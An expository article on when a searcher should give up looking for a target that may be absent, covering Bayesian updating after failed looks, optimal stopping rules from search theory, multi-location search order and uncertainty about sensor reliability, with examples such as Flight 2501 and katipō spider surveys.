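# When an autonomous agent should stop searching for something it may never find

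## Searching for something that may not be there

Anyone searching for something that may not be there, whether a sunken ship, a lost hiker, a rare spider or a fact in a database, has to decide when to stop. The search ends if they find it, but until then they could always have missed it, so they need a stopping rule that does not require certainty. This applies to any *agent*, meaning any person, organisation or AI program that decides for itself whether to look again.

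Northwest Orient Airlines Flight 2501 disappeared in a storm over Lake Michigan in June 1950 with 58 people aboard. In 2004 a nonprofit group, the Michigan Shipwreck Research Association, began searching for the wreck with side-scan sonar, which builds a picture of the lake bed from echoes. According to CBS News' *Group ends search for missing airliner that crashed into Lake Michigan*, the group covered 700 square miles and found nine shipwrecks but no plane. Heinz (2025) reports in *The Search for Flight 2501 Has Ended* that the search took 20 years, 10,000 hours and about $500,000. The association ended the search in June 2025, on the 75th anniversary of the crash.

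Scripps News' *The Disappearance of Flight 2501* recounts that pieces of the plane washed up on the Michigan shore in 1950, so the failure to find the wreck hardly shows that it came down outside Lake Michigan. Valerie van Heest, who led the search, thinks the plane broke into fragments too small for sonar to detect, which sank into the muck. The wreck might also lie outside the 700 square miles searched. Empty sonar images fit both explanations. We need a few terms and one formula to work out how much a failed search should change a searcher's mind.

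### How belief falls with each failed look

The *target* is what the searcher is trying to find. A *look* is one unit of search effort in one place, such as a sonar pass or a database query. The *prior*, p, is the probability, before any look, that the target is somewhere the searcher can reach. The *detection probability*, α, is the probability that one look finds the target if it is in the place searched. The *posterior*, p_n, is the probability that the target is somewhere the searcher can reach, given that n looks have failed.

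Suppose that the target stays put, that every look covers the place where it would be, that the looks succeed or fail independently, and that the searcher never mistakes anything else for the target. A run of n failures can then come about in two ways. The target may be there and every look may have missed it, which has probability p(1 − α)^n. Or the target may be absent, in which case every look is bound to fail, and this has probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the probability that the target is there and every look missed it by the total probability of n failures:

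p_n = p(1 − α)^n / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^n)

In *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, Wintle, Walshe and colleagues give ecologists the same formula, with each repeat visit to a site counting as one look.

Suppose a searcher is 90% sure that the target is there (p = 0.9), and each look has a 30% chance of finding it if it is (α = 0.3). If the target is there, five looks all miss it with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.168. After five failures, the posterior probability that the target is there is therefore 0.9 × 0.168 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.168), or about 0.60. After ten failures, it is about 0.20. To see this by counting cases, suppose there are 1,000 such searches, of which 900 have a target and 100 do not. After ten looks, about 25 of the 900 have still found nothing, as have all of the 100, so the target is there in about 25 of the 125 unsuccessful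 searches.

| Failed looks | Probability that the target is there | Chance that the next look finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 0.0002 | 0.00006 |

The posterior falls with every failure but never reaches zero, so no number of failures can prove that the target is absent. The odds, meaning the probability that the target is there divided by the probability that it is not, start here at 9 to 1. Each failure multiplies them by 1 − α, which is 0.7, so they shrink but stay positive. The same holds for any prior and any α strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, the posterior drops below 5% after 15 failures, below 1% after 20 and below 0.1% after 26.

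People often leave the prior out of this calculation. Wintle and colleagues imagine a species that a survey detects half the time at sites where it lives. The probability that six surveys in a row all miss it at such a site is 0.016. Mistaking that figure for the probability that the species is present is the "inverse fallacy". If the species lives at one in four comparable sites, the probability that it is present after six failed surveys is 0.005. If it lives at three in four, the probability is 0.046, about nine times as high.

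Some search planners make a different mistake by not rescaling their probabilities after a failed search. In an example from the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), an area has a 60% chance of containing the missing object, and a search with a detection probability of 75% fails there. The manual then puts the chance that the area contains the object at 15%, which is 0.6 × 0.25. But that is the chance, before the search, that the object is there and the search misses it. The failure rules out the 45% of cases in which the search would have succeeded, so Bayes' rule divides 0.15 by the remaining 0.55, which gives 27%. The undivided figure is good enough for ranking areas and makes running totals simple, but it understates the chance that the object is in the area. The manual also says that once the cumulative chance of success has reached 99%, further searching has at most a 1%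 chance of finding the survivors. That 1% is also a probability from before the search began. A searcher who has failed despite a 99% chance of success has good reason to suspect the estimates, and the manual does advise planners in that position to ask whether they are looking in the wrong place.

The estimates are usually judgements. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) applied Bayes' rule to two years of failed searches for an airliner lost in the Atlantic. They note that nobody can repeat such a crash 1,000 times and record where the plane falls, and they settled the weights in their prior in discussion with French investigators. They also capped every sensor's detection probability at 0.9, because estimates from manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic in past searches. Their prior gave no weight to places more than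 40 nautical miles from the plane's last known position, because the plane could not have flown further before its signals stopped. Searchers on land seldom have such a firm boundary. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) describes police planning teams who assign a separate probability to the lost person being outside the search area.

Search theory began during the Second World War in a U.S. Navy research group, directed by Philip Morse, that worked on finding enemy submarines. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces the field to the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues there, who had established several of its basic concepts by the spring of 1942. Koopman himself arrived in 1943, according to INFORMS's *Who Was Bernard Koopman?*. The Navy published his *Search and Screening* in 1946.

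### Three questions about another look

A long search raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the target is there, whether another look would find it, and whether another look is worth the effort.

The posterior p_n is only the probability that the target is there. For another look to find the target, it must be there and the look must detect it, so the chance is α × p_n when the looks cover the same ground. Both probabilities fall in the table above, but they can move in opposite directions when each look covers a new place.

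Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, put such a case to 61 students. A letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely to hold it. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time. The neatest solution, which Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* also uses, is to imagine two extra locked drawers that stand for the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere. The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, and each empty drawer leaves one fewer. After i empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − i)/(10 − i), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − i). The chance for the desk falls from 80% to 67% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven, while the chance for the next drawer rises from 10% to 17% and then 33%.

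Only 12 of the 61 students saw that, as more drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises while the chance that it is in the desk at all falls. None of those who gave numbers got a full set right. When Falk and colleagues drew the two locked drawers into the problem for a new group, 18 of 54 solved it, but none of the 54 could then solve an equivalent problem about waiting for a late bus. Someone with one drawer left is right to think both that it is the best bet so far and that the letter is probably not in the desk. This matters for stopping because a searcher who attends only to the next drawer will feel more and more reason to go on as the whole search becomes less likely to succeed.

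Whether another look is worthwhile also depends on the *value of finding*, R, and the *cost per look*, c, measured in the same units. In the numerical example, the next look after ten failures has a 6% chance of success. That is enough to justify looking again for a swimmer who may still be alive, but not for an umbrella. The *external cost*, h, is any part of the cost that falls on people other than the searcher, such as the owner of a server that a program floods with queries. A *stopping rule* sets in advance the failures after which the search ends. The simplest kind compares the chance of success times R with c.

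Flight 2501 shows that knowing something is there does not mean another search will find it. The plane is in the lake, but if van Heest is right about the muck, another sonar pass would almost certainly miss it. Another season of passes would then have been a poor use of the association's money, however much the wreck would have meant to the families. Van Heest told Scripps News that the plane is "impossible to find", which is a judgement about the available ways of looking. She added that the weather might one day churn up the lake bed and expose the debris. Ending active search while keeping the right to resume if new evidence appears is *suspension*, and searchers do sometimes go back. *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370* (Schuler, 2026) describes a renewed search for an aircraft missing for more than 12 years.

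### Doubt that more looks cannot remove

Enough failed looks will bring the posterior as low as anyone likes, but only if the looks can find the target. When α is zero, (1 − α)^n equals 1 for every n, so p_n stays at p. *Irreducible uncertainty* is doubt about the target's presence that no further look of the available kind can remove. The small remainder in the table is not irreducible, because it keeps shrinking as the searcher keeps looking.

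The katipō, a spider that lives in New Zealand's coastal dunes, sometimes shelters under dried seaweed on the strandline, where the tide leaves debris. In *Evidence of absence is not proof of absence*, Hodge and Vink (2017) report 382 half-hour searches of the strandline at New Brighton, near Christchurch, that found no katipō. At three other sites where the same kind of search had found katipō, it had succeeded on seven visits out of ten, so Hodge and Vink set α, the chance that one search detects a population that is present, at 0.7. At that rate, the chance of missing a population 382 times in a row is about 2 in 10^200, and the posterior probability that katipō are present is practically zero whatever the prior. Vink later returned and also searched the dunes behind the beach. Three half-hour searches at the southern end, about a month apart, found 35 katipō. There were still none on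 the strandline, perhaps because of the strong easterly wind.

The arithmetic was sound, but the detection probability was wrong for that beach. It came from ten visits, all to sites where strandline searching had already worked at least once, so it left out any place where katipō live but avoid the strandline. At New Brighton the true α of a strandline look was probably close to zero, and Hodge and Vink learned almost nothing about the dunes from the last 300 searches. The first attempt at a different kind of look, half an hour in the southern dunes, turned up 13 katipō. An absent target and a useless method produce exactly the same record, so a searcher in the middle of such a run can't use the record to tell which one is the problem.

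### What kinds of evidence there are

Mathematics can show what follows from stated assumptions. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) prove that in their model a search for an innovation, once begun, should never end before it succeeds, even though there is a positive probability that it never will. Such a proof is useful to a real searcher only as far as its assumptions fit the case. Histories of searches for lost submarines and aircraft show how people chose p and α under pressure and what they got wrong, although searches that end in a discovery are more likely to be written about. Rescue records and species surveys cover many searches and so can yield frequencies, but when nothing was found, they rarely include the truth about whether anything was there.

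An experimenter does know whether there is a target to find, having decided whether to hide one. This makes experiments especially useful for studying *AI agents*, programs built on a language model that choose and carry out their own steps with tools. A researcher can ask an agent to find a fact that its files do not contain, and count how many times it looks before giving up. The count may depend as much on the *harness*, the software around the model that runs its tools and can enforce limits on it, as on the model, so a result for one system need not hold for another. Incidents with deployed agents show that a runaway search can happen in ordinary use, and what the consequences were. They cannot show how often it happens, because searches that stop in good time are not reported.

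## The stopping rule when the probabilities are known

Suppose a searcher knows the prior p, the detection probability α, the value R of finding the target and the cost c of each look. Few real searchers know α this well, and the next section deals with uncertainty about it. The simple case still shows what a good stopping rule looks like and how strongly the length of a search should depend on each of the four numbers.

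### One place

After n failed looks, the next look costs c and finds the target with probability αp_n, so it brings in αp_nR on average. The searcher should look again while

αp_nR > c

and stop at the first failure after which the left side no longer exceeds the right. In other words, the search ends once the posterior p_n has fallen to c/(αR) or below.

In the earlier example, p was 0.9 and α was 0.3. Suppose finding the target is worth 100 and each look costs 2. The search should then stop once the posterior falls below 2/(0.3 × 100), or 6.7%. After 13 failures the posterior is 8.0%, and the next look gains 2.41 on average, more than its cost. After 14 failures the posterior is 5.8% and the next look would gain only 1.73, so the search ends. Out of 1,000 such searches, about 894 find the target and 106 do not, including about 6 in which the target was there. Continuing would find some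 of those six, but it would require extra looks in all 106 searches, and these would cost more than the finds are worth.

Each failure multiplies the odds by 1 − α, which makes it possible to calculate the stopping point directly. It is the smallest whole number of failures that is at least

ln[(p / (1 − p)) × (αR/c − 1)] / ln[1 / (1 − α)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If αR is no larger than c, or the result is zero or negative, the search should not begin.

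The limit on failed looks grows with the logarithm of the value of finding the target, so each tenfold increase in R adds only six or seven looks. The searcher stops after 14 failures when R = 100, 21 when R = 1,000, and 40 when R = 1,000,000. Raising the prior p from 0.9 to 0.99 while R stays at 100 also moves the limit from 14 to 21.

The effect of α is less regular. Lowering it lengthens the search at first, because each failure is weaker evidence that the target is absent. If a look detects the target 90% of the time, the search should stop after three failures. The limit rises to 14 at 30%, 35 at 10% and 50 at 3%. At 2% the search should never start, because a look would bring in at most 2 on average even if the target were certainly there.

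The next table shows how different limits perform in the example with R = 100.

| Most looks allowed | Chance of finding the target | Average number of looks | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.9% | 3.0 | 68.9 |
| 10 | 87.5% | 3.9 | 79.6 |
| 14 | 89.4% | 4.4 | 80.6 |
| 20 | 89.9% | 5.0 | 79.9 |
| 30 | 90.0% | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| 100 | 90.0% | 13.0 | 64.0 |
| 420 | 90.0% | 45.0 | 0.0 |

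A searcher who stops after 10 or 20 failures does almost as well as one who stops after exactly 14. Setting no limit, or a very high one, does much worse. One search in ten has no target, and in those searches each extra look allowed costs 2, which averages 0.2 across all searches. With a limit of 420 looks, these costs cancel the entire value of the search.

### Why one step ahead is enough

The rule compares stopping now with taking one more look and then stopping. It ignores longer plans, such as taking five more looks, which might be worthwhile even when a single look is not.

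If there is only one place to search and the next look is not worth taking, no plan for several more looks is worthwhile either. The searcher would reach the last look in such a plan only after the earlier ones had failed, when the chance of success would be lower than it is now. That look would therefore not be worth taking, and the searcher should drop it from the plan. The same reasoning then applies to the look before it, and so on until none is left.

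*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of a textbook on optimal stopping by Ferguson, gives the general version. A stopping problem is *monotone* if, whenever one more step is not worth taking, no later step will be worth taking, whatever happens in between. In a monotone problem with a fixed last step, looking one step ahead is optimal. The proof works by removing the last look from a plan, and an endless plan has no last look, so unlimited searches need a further condition. For example, suppose a game pays 1/(n + 1) to someone who quits after n steps and 2 to someone who never quits. A player who looks one step ahead quits at once and gets 1 instead of 2. The searches described here avoid this problem because the reward has an upper limit while the costs keep adding up. Ferguson sets the search of a single place as an exercise and credits it to Milton Chew, who worked on the problem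 in the 1960s.

Until the search succeeds, the searcher learns only that another look has failed. It can therefore work out the limit before starting and loses nothing by committing to it, as long as the four numbers are right.

Some searchers also owe a penalty if they give up, such as a contractor who would have to refund the client. Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, points out that a penalty K for quitting is equivalent to adding K to the reward R for finding the target. A searcher who never starts also owes K, so K can count as lost from the start, and finding the target recovers K and earns R. The stopping rule is therefore the same as before, with R + K in place of R. In the example, where the reward is 100, adding a penalty of 900 raises the limit from 14 failures to 21.

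### Where to look when there are several places

With several places, the searcher must also decide where to look. Let place i have probability p_i of containing the target, detection probability α_i and cost c_i. Suppose first that the target is certainly in one of the places and that the searcher keeps looking until it is found. The statistician David Blackwell found the search order that minimizes the expected cost. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, traces the result to a 1964 paper that reported it and to an independent proof by Black in 1965.

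Before each look, the searcher works out α_ip_i/c_i for every place, which is the chance that the next look there finds the target, divided by the cost of that look. The searcher looks in the place with the highest ratio. If the look fails, the searcher uses Bayes' rule to lower the probability for that place and raise it for the others, then compares the new ratios.

The best place to look first is not always the most likely one. Suppose the target is in place A with probability 0.7 and in place B with probability 0.3. A look finds the target 30% of the time if it is in A and 80% of the time if it is in B, and every look takes the same effort. The first look has a 0.21 chance of success in A and 0.24 in B, so the searcher should start with B. If that look fails, the searcher should look in A up to five times before returning to B.

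Ross's proof compares two plans that differ only in the order of two consecutive looks, one in place i and one in place j. The chance that at least one look succeeds is the same in either order, and so are the searcher's beliefs if both fail. The order matters only because the second look is unnecessary if the first succeeds. Starting with i saves c_j with probability α_ip_i, and starting with j saves c_i with probability α_jp_j. Starting with i is therefore better exactly when α_ip_i/c_i is larger than α_jp_j/c_j. A searcher can improve any plan that breaks this order by swapping consecutive looks.

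Black's proof, which Lidbetter retells, uses a graph with the total cost so far on the horizontal axis and the probability of having found the target by then on the vertical axis. Each look adds a line segment whose slope is its chance of success divided by its cost. The expected cost depends on the area above the curve, and taking the steepest segments first minimizes that area. The searcher can always follow this order because the slopes get smaller with each look in the same place, so those looks stay in sequence.

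*Fast or Slow* (Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin, 2018) describes the ratio as a Gittins index, a score that lets someone compare options one by one without planning for every combination of them. It also recounts a result of Chew and Joseph Kadane that if all looks cost the same, Blackwell's order gives the highest chance of success within any given number of looks. In that case, a searcher whose money may run out unpredictably can therefore use the same order as one with plenty.

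The problem is harder when there are two ways to search each place. A bomb squad might have a dog, which is fast, and a metal detector, which is slower but misses less. Clarkson and colleagues prove that if the slow method has at least as high a detection probability per minute in some place, the squad never needs the fast one there. But even where the fast method has the higher detection probability per minute, the slow one is sometimes better, depending on the other places and on how likely each is to contain the target.

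### Ross's searcher, who may give up

Blackwell's searcher cannot stop. Ross (1969) added a reward for finding the target and let the searcher quit at any time. If the reward is the same wherever the target is, the searcher should, at each step, either search the place with the highest αp/c or stop.

To see why, suppose that a searcher follows such a plan and skips place i, which had the highest ratio at the start. The last look, in some place k, must have been worth its cost. But i's ratio started at least as high as k's and still is, because only looks in i could have lowered it relative to k's. A look in i must also be worth its cost, so the searcher is wrong to stop.

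The result can fail when the rewards differ. In one of Ross's examples, the target is in place A with probability 3/4, where it is worth nothing, and in place B with probability 1/4, where it is worth 210. A look always finds the target if it is there, and each look costs 10, so the ratio αp/c is three times as high in A as in B. But looking in B first gains 42.50 on average (a quarter of 210, less the cost of 10), while looking in A first gains only 40. In another of Ross's examples, a look in A costs 5 and everything else is the same. Looking in A first then gains 45 on average, which makes it the better plan even though finding the target there earns nothing. Three times out of four, the searcher finds the worthless target for 5 and avoids spending 10 on a look in B. Otherwise, the searcher learns that the target is in B.

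Ross's proofs also require every look to cost something. Suppose that a look in A is free and finds the target half the time if it is there, while a look in B costs 1 and always finds the target if it is there. The target is worth 10 wherever it is found, and is in A with probability 0.1 and in B with probability 0.9. Looking in B first and then in A for as long as necessary gains 9 on average. One free look in A beforehand raises this to 9.05, two raise it to 9.075, and each further free look brings it closer to 9.1. But a searcher who keeps putting B off for another free look never looks there and gains only 1 on average. Following the ratio of success to cost leads to this mistake, because the ratio is infinite for a free look.

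### A target that is certainly there

Ross proves that when the target is certainly in one of the places, the best rule is never to stop searching before finding it if the sum of c_i/(α_iR_i) over all the places is below 1, where R_i is the value of finding the target in place i. Stopping is right only if no place is worth another look, which requires each p_i to be no higher than c_i/(α_iR_i). Since the p_i add up to 1, if these limits add up to less than 1, at least one p_i must exceed its limit. Some place is therefore always worth searching, however many looks have failed.

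With α = 0.3, c = 2 and R = 100, each place contributes 1/15 to the sum. A searcher who is certain the target is in one of 14 or fewer such places should therefore keep searching until they find it.

*Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process* (Iida, 1984) considers a searcher who can divide effort between places as finely as they like. After enough failures, the ratio αp/c becomes equal everywhere. The searcher then splits the effort to keep it equal, and further failures no longer change the probabilities. From that point on, the expected cost of finding the target is always the sum of c_i/α_i. If the reward is the same everywhere and exceeds this sum, continuing remains equally worthwhile however long the search goes on.

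This balanced state is also the least favourable one for the searcher, because any other set of probabilities would give at least one place a higher ratio. Lidbetter considers an opponent who hides the target to make the search last as long as possible. If the detection probability is the same everywhere, the opponent's best strategy is to choose the hiding place at random using the balanced probabilities.

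### One place that nobody can search

Never stopping is justified only if the searcher is certain that the target is within reach. Suppose there are two equally likely places, again with α = 0.3, c = 2 and R = 100. The sum of c/(αR) is 0.13, so the searcher should never stop. Now suppose there is also a small probability that the target is somewhere the searcher cannot look. As the searcher alternates between the two places, each failure makes it more likely that the target is out of reach.

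| Prior probability that the target is out of reach | Failures before stopping | Probability that it is out of reach when the search ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never stop | 0 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 88% |
| 1% | 38 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 89% |

A searcher with even a one-in-a-thousand doubt that the object is there should give up after 50 looks instead of searching forever. Reducing the doubt from 10% to 0.1% only about doubles the limit. The same applies to searching a single place with p = 0.9, because the remaining 10% covers everywhere the searcher does not look. If p were 1, each look would bring in 30 on average at a cost of 2, and the searcher would never have a reason to stop.

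Ross treats an unsearchable place as one where α is zero, which makes its c/(αR) infinite, so the sum can never be below 1. Iida gets the same result by making the cost of searching a place infinite, and shows that the search should then end eventually, whatever the other places are like.

The condition for stopping can be hard to calculate, though. Chew (1973), in *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, studied a searcher with m searchable places, one unsearchable place and a penalty for quitting without the target. Theorists already knew the best order of looks but not when to stop. Chew showed that if the penalty meets a certain constraint, which does not depend on the prior probabilities, the searcher can find the stopping point by considering plans of at most m more looks.

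### When looking a few steps ahead is not enough

When there is only one place to search, each failed look lowers the chance that the next will succeed. When there are several, a failure in one makes the object more likely to be in the others, so a look that is not worthwhile now may become worthwhile later. Ross gives an example with two places in which even planning two steps ahead leads to the wrong decision.

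The target is in A with probability 0.4 and in B with probability 0.6. If the target is there, a look in A always detects it and a look in B detects it 65% of the time. Every look costs 50, and the target is worth 100. A look in A returns 40 on average and a look in B returns 39, so neither is worth its cost on its own. The best single look is in A, which loses 10 on average.

If the look in A fails, the target is certainly in B, and a look there brings in 65 for a cost of 50, a gain of 15. The searcher reaches this second look with probability 0.6, so adding it to the plan is worth 9. That does not cover the loss of 10 on the first look, and no other plan of two looks does better. A searcher who plans two looks ahead therefore does not start.

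A second look in B changes the result. The agent takes it only if the first look in B has also failed, which happens in 35% of the cases where the target is there. This second look is then worth 15 again, because the target is still certain to be in B.

| Plan | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 |
| A | −10 |
| A, then B | −1 |
| A, then B up to twice | 2.15 |
| A, then B until the target turns up | 3.85 |

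The searcher should start and then never stop. The sum of c/(αR) in this case is 1.27, above 1, so Ross's condition for never stopping is sufficient but not necessary.

The example of the letter in the desk, from the previous section, shows that a searcher may need to look more than two steps ahead. Each of the eight drawers had a 10% chance of holding the letter, and every empty one raised the chance for the next. Suppose the letter is worth 100 and each drawer costs 12 to open. Opening only the first drawer then loses 2 on average. Plans to open up to two, three or four drawers also lose money on average, so someone who considered only the next four drawers would not open any. But a plan to open up to five gains 2 on average, and a plan to open all eight if necessary gains 17.60.

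Looking a few steps ahead is still useful, because it can only err by stopping too soon. As Ferguson explains, if some short plan is better than stopping, then going on is right. If no short plan is worthwhile, a longer one still might be. To be sure that stopping is right, the searcher must check whether any further run of failures could make a look worth its cost. In the two-place search with a 10% chance that the target is out of reach, no run of failures after the first 24 could raise the value of a look above 1.76. Each look costs 2, so stopping after those 24 failures is right. Ross's example and the desk example both fail this test, because a further run of failures could make a look worth its cost.

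Ross also shows that if the cost and the reward are the same everywhere, the best plan of up to n looks falls short of the best plan of any length by at most (R − c)²/(nc). In the example with A and B, this bound is 50/n, or 25 for plans of two looks. The actual loss is 3.85, so the bound is loose, but it shrinks as n grows.

Part of the difficulty is that a look can't be divided. Iida shows that if the searcher can divide effort as finely as they like and the reward is the same everywhere, looking only an instant ahead is optimal again. If the rewards differ, it isn't optimal even when effort can be divided. In one of Iida's examples, the target is worth 2 in one place and 0.8 in the other. At the start, a little effort brings in 0.90 per unit of cost in the first place and 0.98 in the second, so neither seems worth searching. The best policy is still to search the second place for a while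 and then both at once until the target turns up, because the early failures shift the probability towards the first place, where the target is worth more.

Planners may also disagree about the probabilities. Ross proves that the set of beliefs under which stopping is right is convex, so if two planners would each stop given their own probabilities, they should also stop given any average of the two. But if two planners would each search, it doesn't follow that they should search given an average of their probabilities. Suppose that a look costs 70 and never misses, and that the target is worth 100. One planner is certain that the target is in A and the other is certain that it is in B, so each would search, for a gain of 30. If they average their probabilities equally, each place has a probability of one half. Searching one place and then, if necessary, the other would lose 5 on average,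 so they should not start.

A moving target complicates the search further because it may enter a place after the searcher has looked there. Ross conjectured that, with two places, the searcher should always look in the first if the probability that the target is there is above a certain threshold, and in the second if it is below. MacPhee and Jordan proved some cases, and Li (2026) completed the proof in *A proof of Ross's conjecture for two-site moving-target search*. The problem is difficult because each failed look changes the searcher's belief twice, once because the look found nothing and again because the target may have moved. The theorem doesn't cover when to give up, because Li's searcher has no option to quit.

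## Stopping when the detection probability or the prior may be wrong

In the previous section, each miss was treated as bad luck, and the next look had the same chance of detecting the target as the last. But misses can share a cause. If a sonar is faulty or the wreck lies under mud, every pass will miss it, just as every strandline search at New Brighton missed the katipō. A searcher who allows for this should stop sooner and end up far less sure that the target is absent.

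### A sensor that may be blind

Let u be the probability that the sensor cannot see the target at all. If the target is there, a blind sensor is certain to miss it n times, and a working one does so with probability (1 − α)^n. The probability of n misses is therefore

m_n = u + (1 − u)(1 − α)^n

and Bayes' rule gives

p_n = p × m_n / (1 − p + p × m_n)

As n grows, m_n falls towards u and not towards zero, so the posterior tends to

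pu / (1 − p + pu)

This limit is the irreducible uncertainty. No number of failed searches can reduce the odds that the target is there to less than u times their initial value.

With p = 0.9, α = 0.3, R = 100 and c = 2 as before, and u = 0.2, 900 of every 1,000 searches have a target, and in 180 of those the sensor cannot detect it. After 11 looks, the searches that have found nothing are those 180, the 100 with no target, and about 14 of the other 720. The target is there in 194 of these 294 searches, or 66%. More looks can find only the remaining 14 targets, so the posterior will never fall below 180/280, or 64%.

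The next look can succeed only in those 14 searches out of 294, and then only 30% of the time. Its expected return is 1.45, less than its cost of 2, while the expected return after ten failures was still 2.03. The search should therefore end after 11 failures, three fewer than if the sensor were known to work, even though the searcher still thinks the target is probably there.

| Chance that the sensor is blind (u) | Failures before stopping | Probability that the target is there when the search ends | Lowest value the posterior can approach |
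|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 6% | 0 |
| 1% | 14 | 13% | 8% |
| 5% | 13 | 35% | 31% |
| 20% | 11 | 66% | 64% |
| 50% | 7 | 83% | 82% |

The previous section's formula for the stopping point still works if we replace p with p(1 − u), the probability that the target is there and visible. The threshold must also apply to the posterior probability that the target is there and visible. With u = 0.2, a searcher who instead waits for the overall posterior to fall to 6.7% will never stop.

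Folding the doubt about the sensor into α wrongly treats the misses as independent. It assumes that the sensor will eventually find a target that is there, when a sensor that may be blind might never find it. For example, the first look has a 24% chance of detecting a target that is there (80% of 30%). A planner who set α to 0.24 for every look would stop after 17 failures and put the probability that the target is there at 8%, when it should be 64%.

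Doubt about the sensor is also a reason to stop, even for a searcher who is certain that the target is there. In the example, if p is 1 and the sensor certainly works, the searcher should never give up. If u is 0.2 instead, the searcher should stop after 12 failures, although p is still 1.

### Looking again and looking differently

After 11 failures, one more look with the old sensor is worth 1.45. Suppose the searcher can get a second sensor with the same α and cost per look. It also has a 20% chance of being blind to the target, independently of the first. Its first look has a 16% chance of success (0.66 × 0.8 × 0.3) and is worth about 16. The best search with the new sensor lasts up to eight looks and gains about 39 on average, so the searcher should be willing to pay up to that amount to switch.

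The same run of failures can therefore be a reason to stop repeating a search and a reason to try a different method. The value of switching depends largely on whether the new method fails independently of the old one. A second sonar would probably have the same trouble with mud as the first, and if so, using it would be worth little more than another pass with the first.

A searcher who stops to improve the equipment has less time to look. Nakai (1987), in *Continuous-Time Search Model with Improvements of Detection Rates*, studied how to divide a fixed total time T between improving the detection rate and searching. Nakai proves that at least one optimal plan is to make all the improvements first and then only search, since an improvement helps every look that comes after it. With a single place to search, let the detection rate start at b and rise by a for each unit of time spent on improvement.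 Improvement is worthwhile only if T is longer than b/a, and the searcher should then spend half of the time in excess of b/a on it. If the rate starts at 1 and rises by 3, a searcher with three units of time should spend 1.33 of them on improvement, which reduces the chance of missing a target that is there from 5% to 0.02%.

Nakai's searcher knows in advance how much each improvement will help. Someone who has only begun to suspect the sensor after 11 failures doesn't know how much a new one would help, and may want to test the current sensor before paying for another.

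### Estimating the sensor during the search

Operations researchers took up this problem after the U.S. Navy's 1968 search for the submarine Scorpion. According to *Adaptive Search and Stop with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (Kishi and Tatsuno, 1981), planners learned during that search that they had to allow for uncertainty about how well their sensors worked. *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* (Richardson and Belkin, 1972) derives the best plan for a sensor whose *sweep width*, a measure of how wide a strip it effectively covers, is fixed but unknown. It also derives a rule for ending an unsuccessful search when the target's value never rises over time and the cost of searching never falls.

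They described the searcher's doubt about the detection rate with a gamma distribution, which spreads probability over every rate above zero. This makes a failed search much weaker evidence that the target is absent. Suppose the rate has a gamma distribution with shape 2 and a mean of 2 per unit of time. If the searcher knew the rate was exactly 2, the chance of searching for five units of time and missing a target that is there would be about 1 in 22,000. With the gamma distribution it is 1 in 36, because a long failure mostly indicates a weak sensor.

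Doubt about the sensor also affects where to look. Richardson and Belkin claimed that more doubt should make a searcher spread out more slowly from the most likely location. In a 1975 correction, *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans*, Belkin showed that this is true only after the search has been failing for some time. Before then, more doubt makes the search spread faster.

Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, extended the stopping rule to a target that may be absent. At each moment, the searcher multiplies the probability that the target is there by the current estimate of the detection rate and by the value of finding it, and stops when the product falls to the cost per unit of time. Both the probability and the estimated rate fall as the search goes on, so the searcher again needs to look only one step ahead. If the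 target is certainly there, the rule is the same as Richardson and Belkin's. In the gamma example, the estimated rate after t units of time is 2/(1 + t). With a value of 100 and a cost of 2 per unit of time, a searcher who is certain the target is there initially expects to find it in one unit of time, but should keep searching for up to 99 units before giving up.

Ninety-nine units is a long time because this gamma distribution gives very little weight to nearly useless sensors and none to a blind one. Tatsuno and Kisi assume that the expected time to find a target that is present is finite, which rules out any positive u. The posterior in their model always falls to zero, so these results do not cover the case in which it levels off at 64%.

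In 1981, Kishi (also spelled Kisi) and Tatsuno introduced a way to learn about the sensor. Before starting, the searcher scatters *dummies* in the area, objects that give the same signal as the target. Whenever the sensor detects a dummy, the searcher counts it, puts it back and loses track of where it is.

The blind-sensor example shows why this helps. Suppose the sensor is blind either to everything of the target's kind or to nothing. After 11 failures, the searcher puts the probability that the target is there at 66%. If the sensor then detects a dummy, it is not blind, so the failures count in full and the probability drops to 15%. Another look is worth 4.5, and the search should go on, up to the original limit of 14. If the searcher learns instead that the sensor is blind, the failures are no evidence that the target is absent, and the probability returns to 90%. But the dummy has to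 be hidden by whatever might be hiding the target. A dummy lying on top of the mud doesn't test whether sonar can detect a wreck underneath.

Kishi and Tatsuno considered a searcher who stops when the posterior falls to a chosen level γ. Without dummies, the chance of finding the target is then (p − γ)/(1 − γ), where p is the prior. The searcher's beliefs about the sensor affect only how long the search takes. The formula holds because the posterior ends at 1 if the target is found and at γ otherwise, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, must equal p. With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, the chance is 47%.

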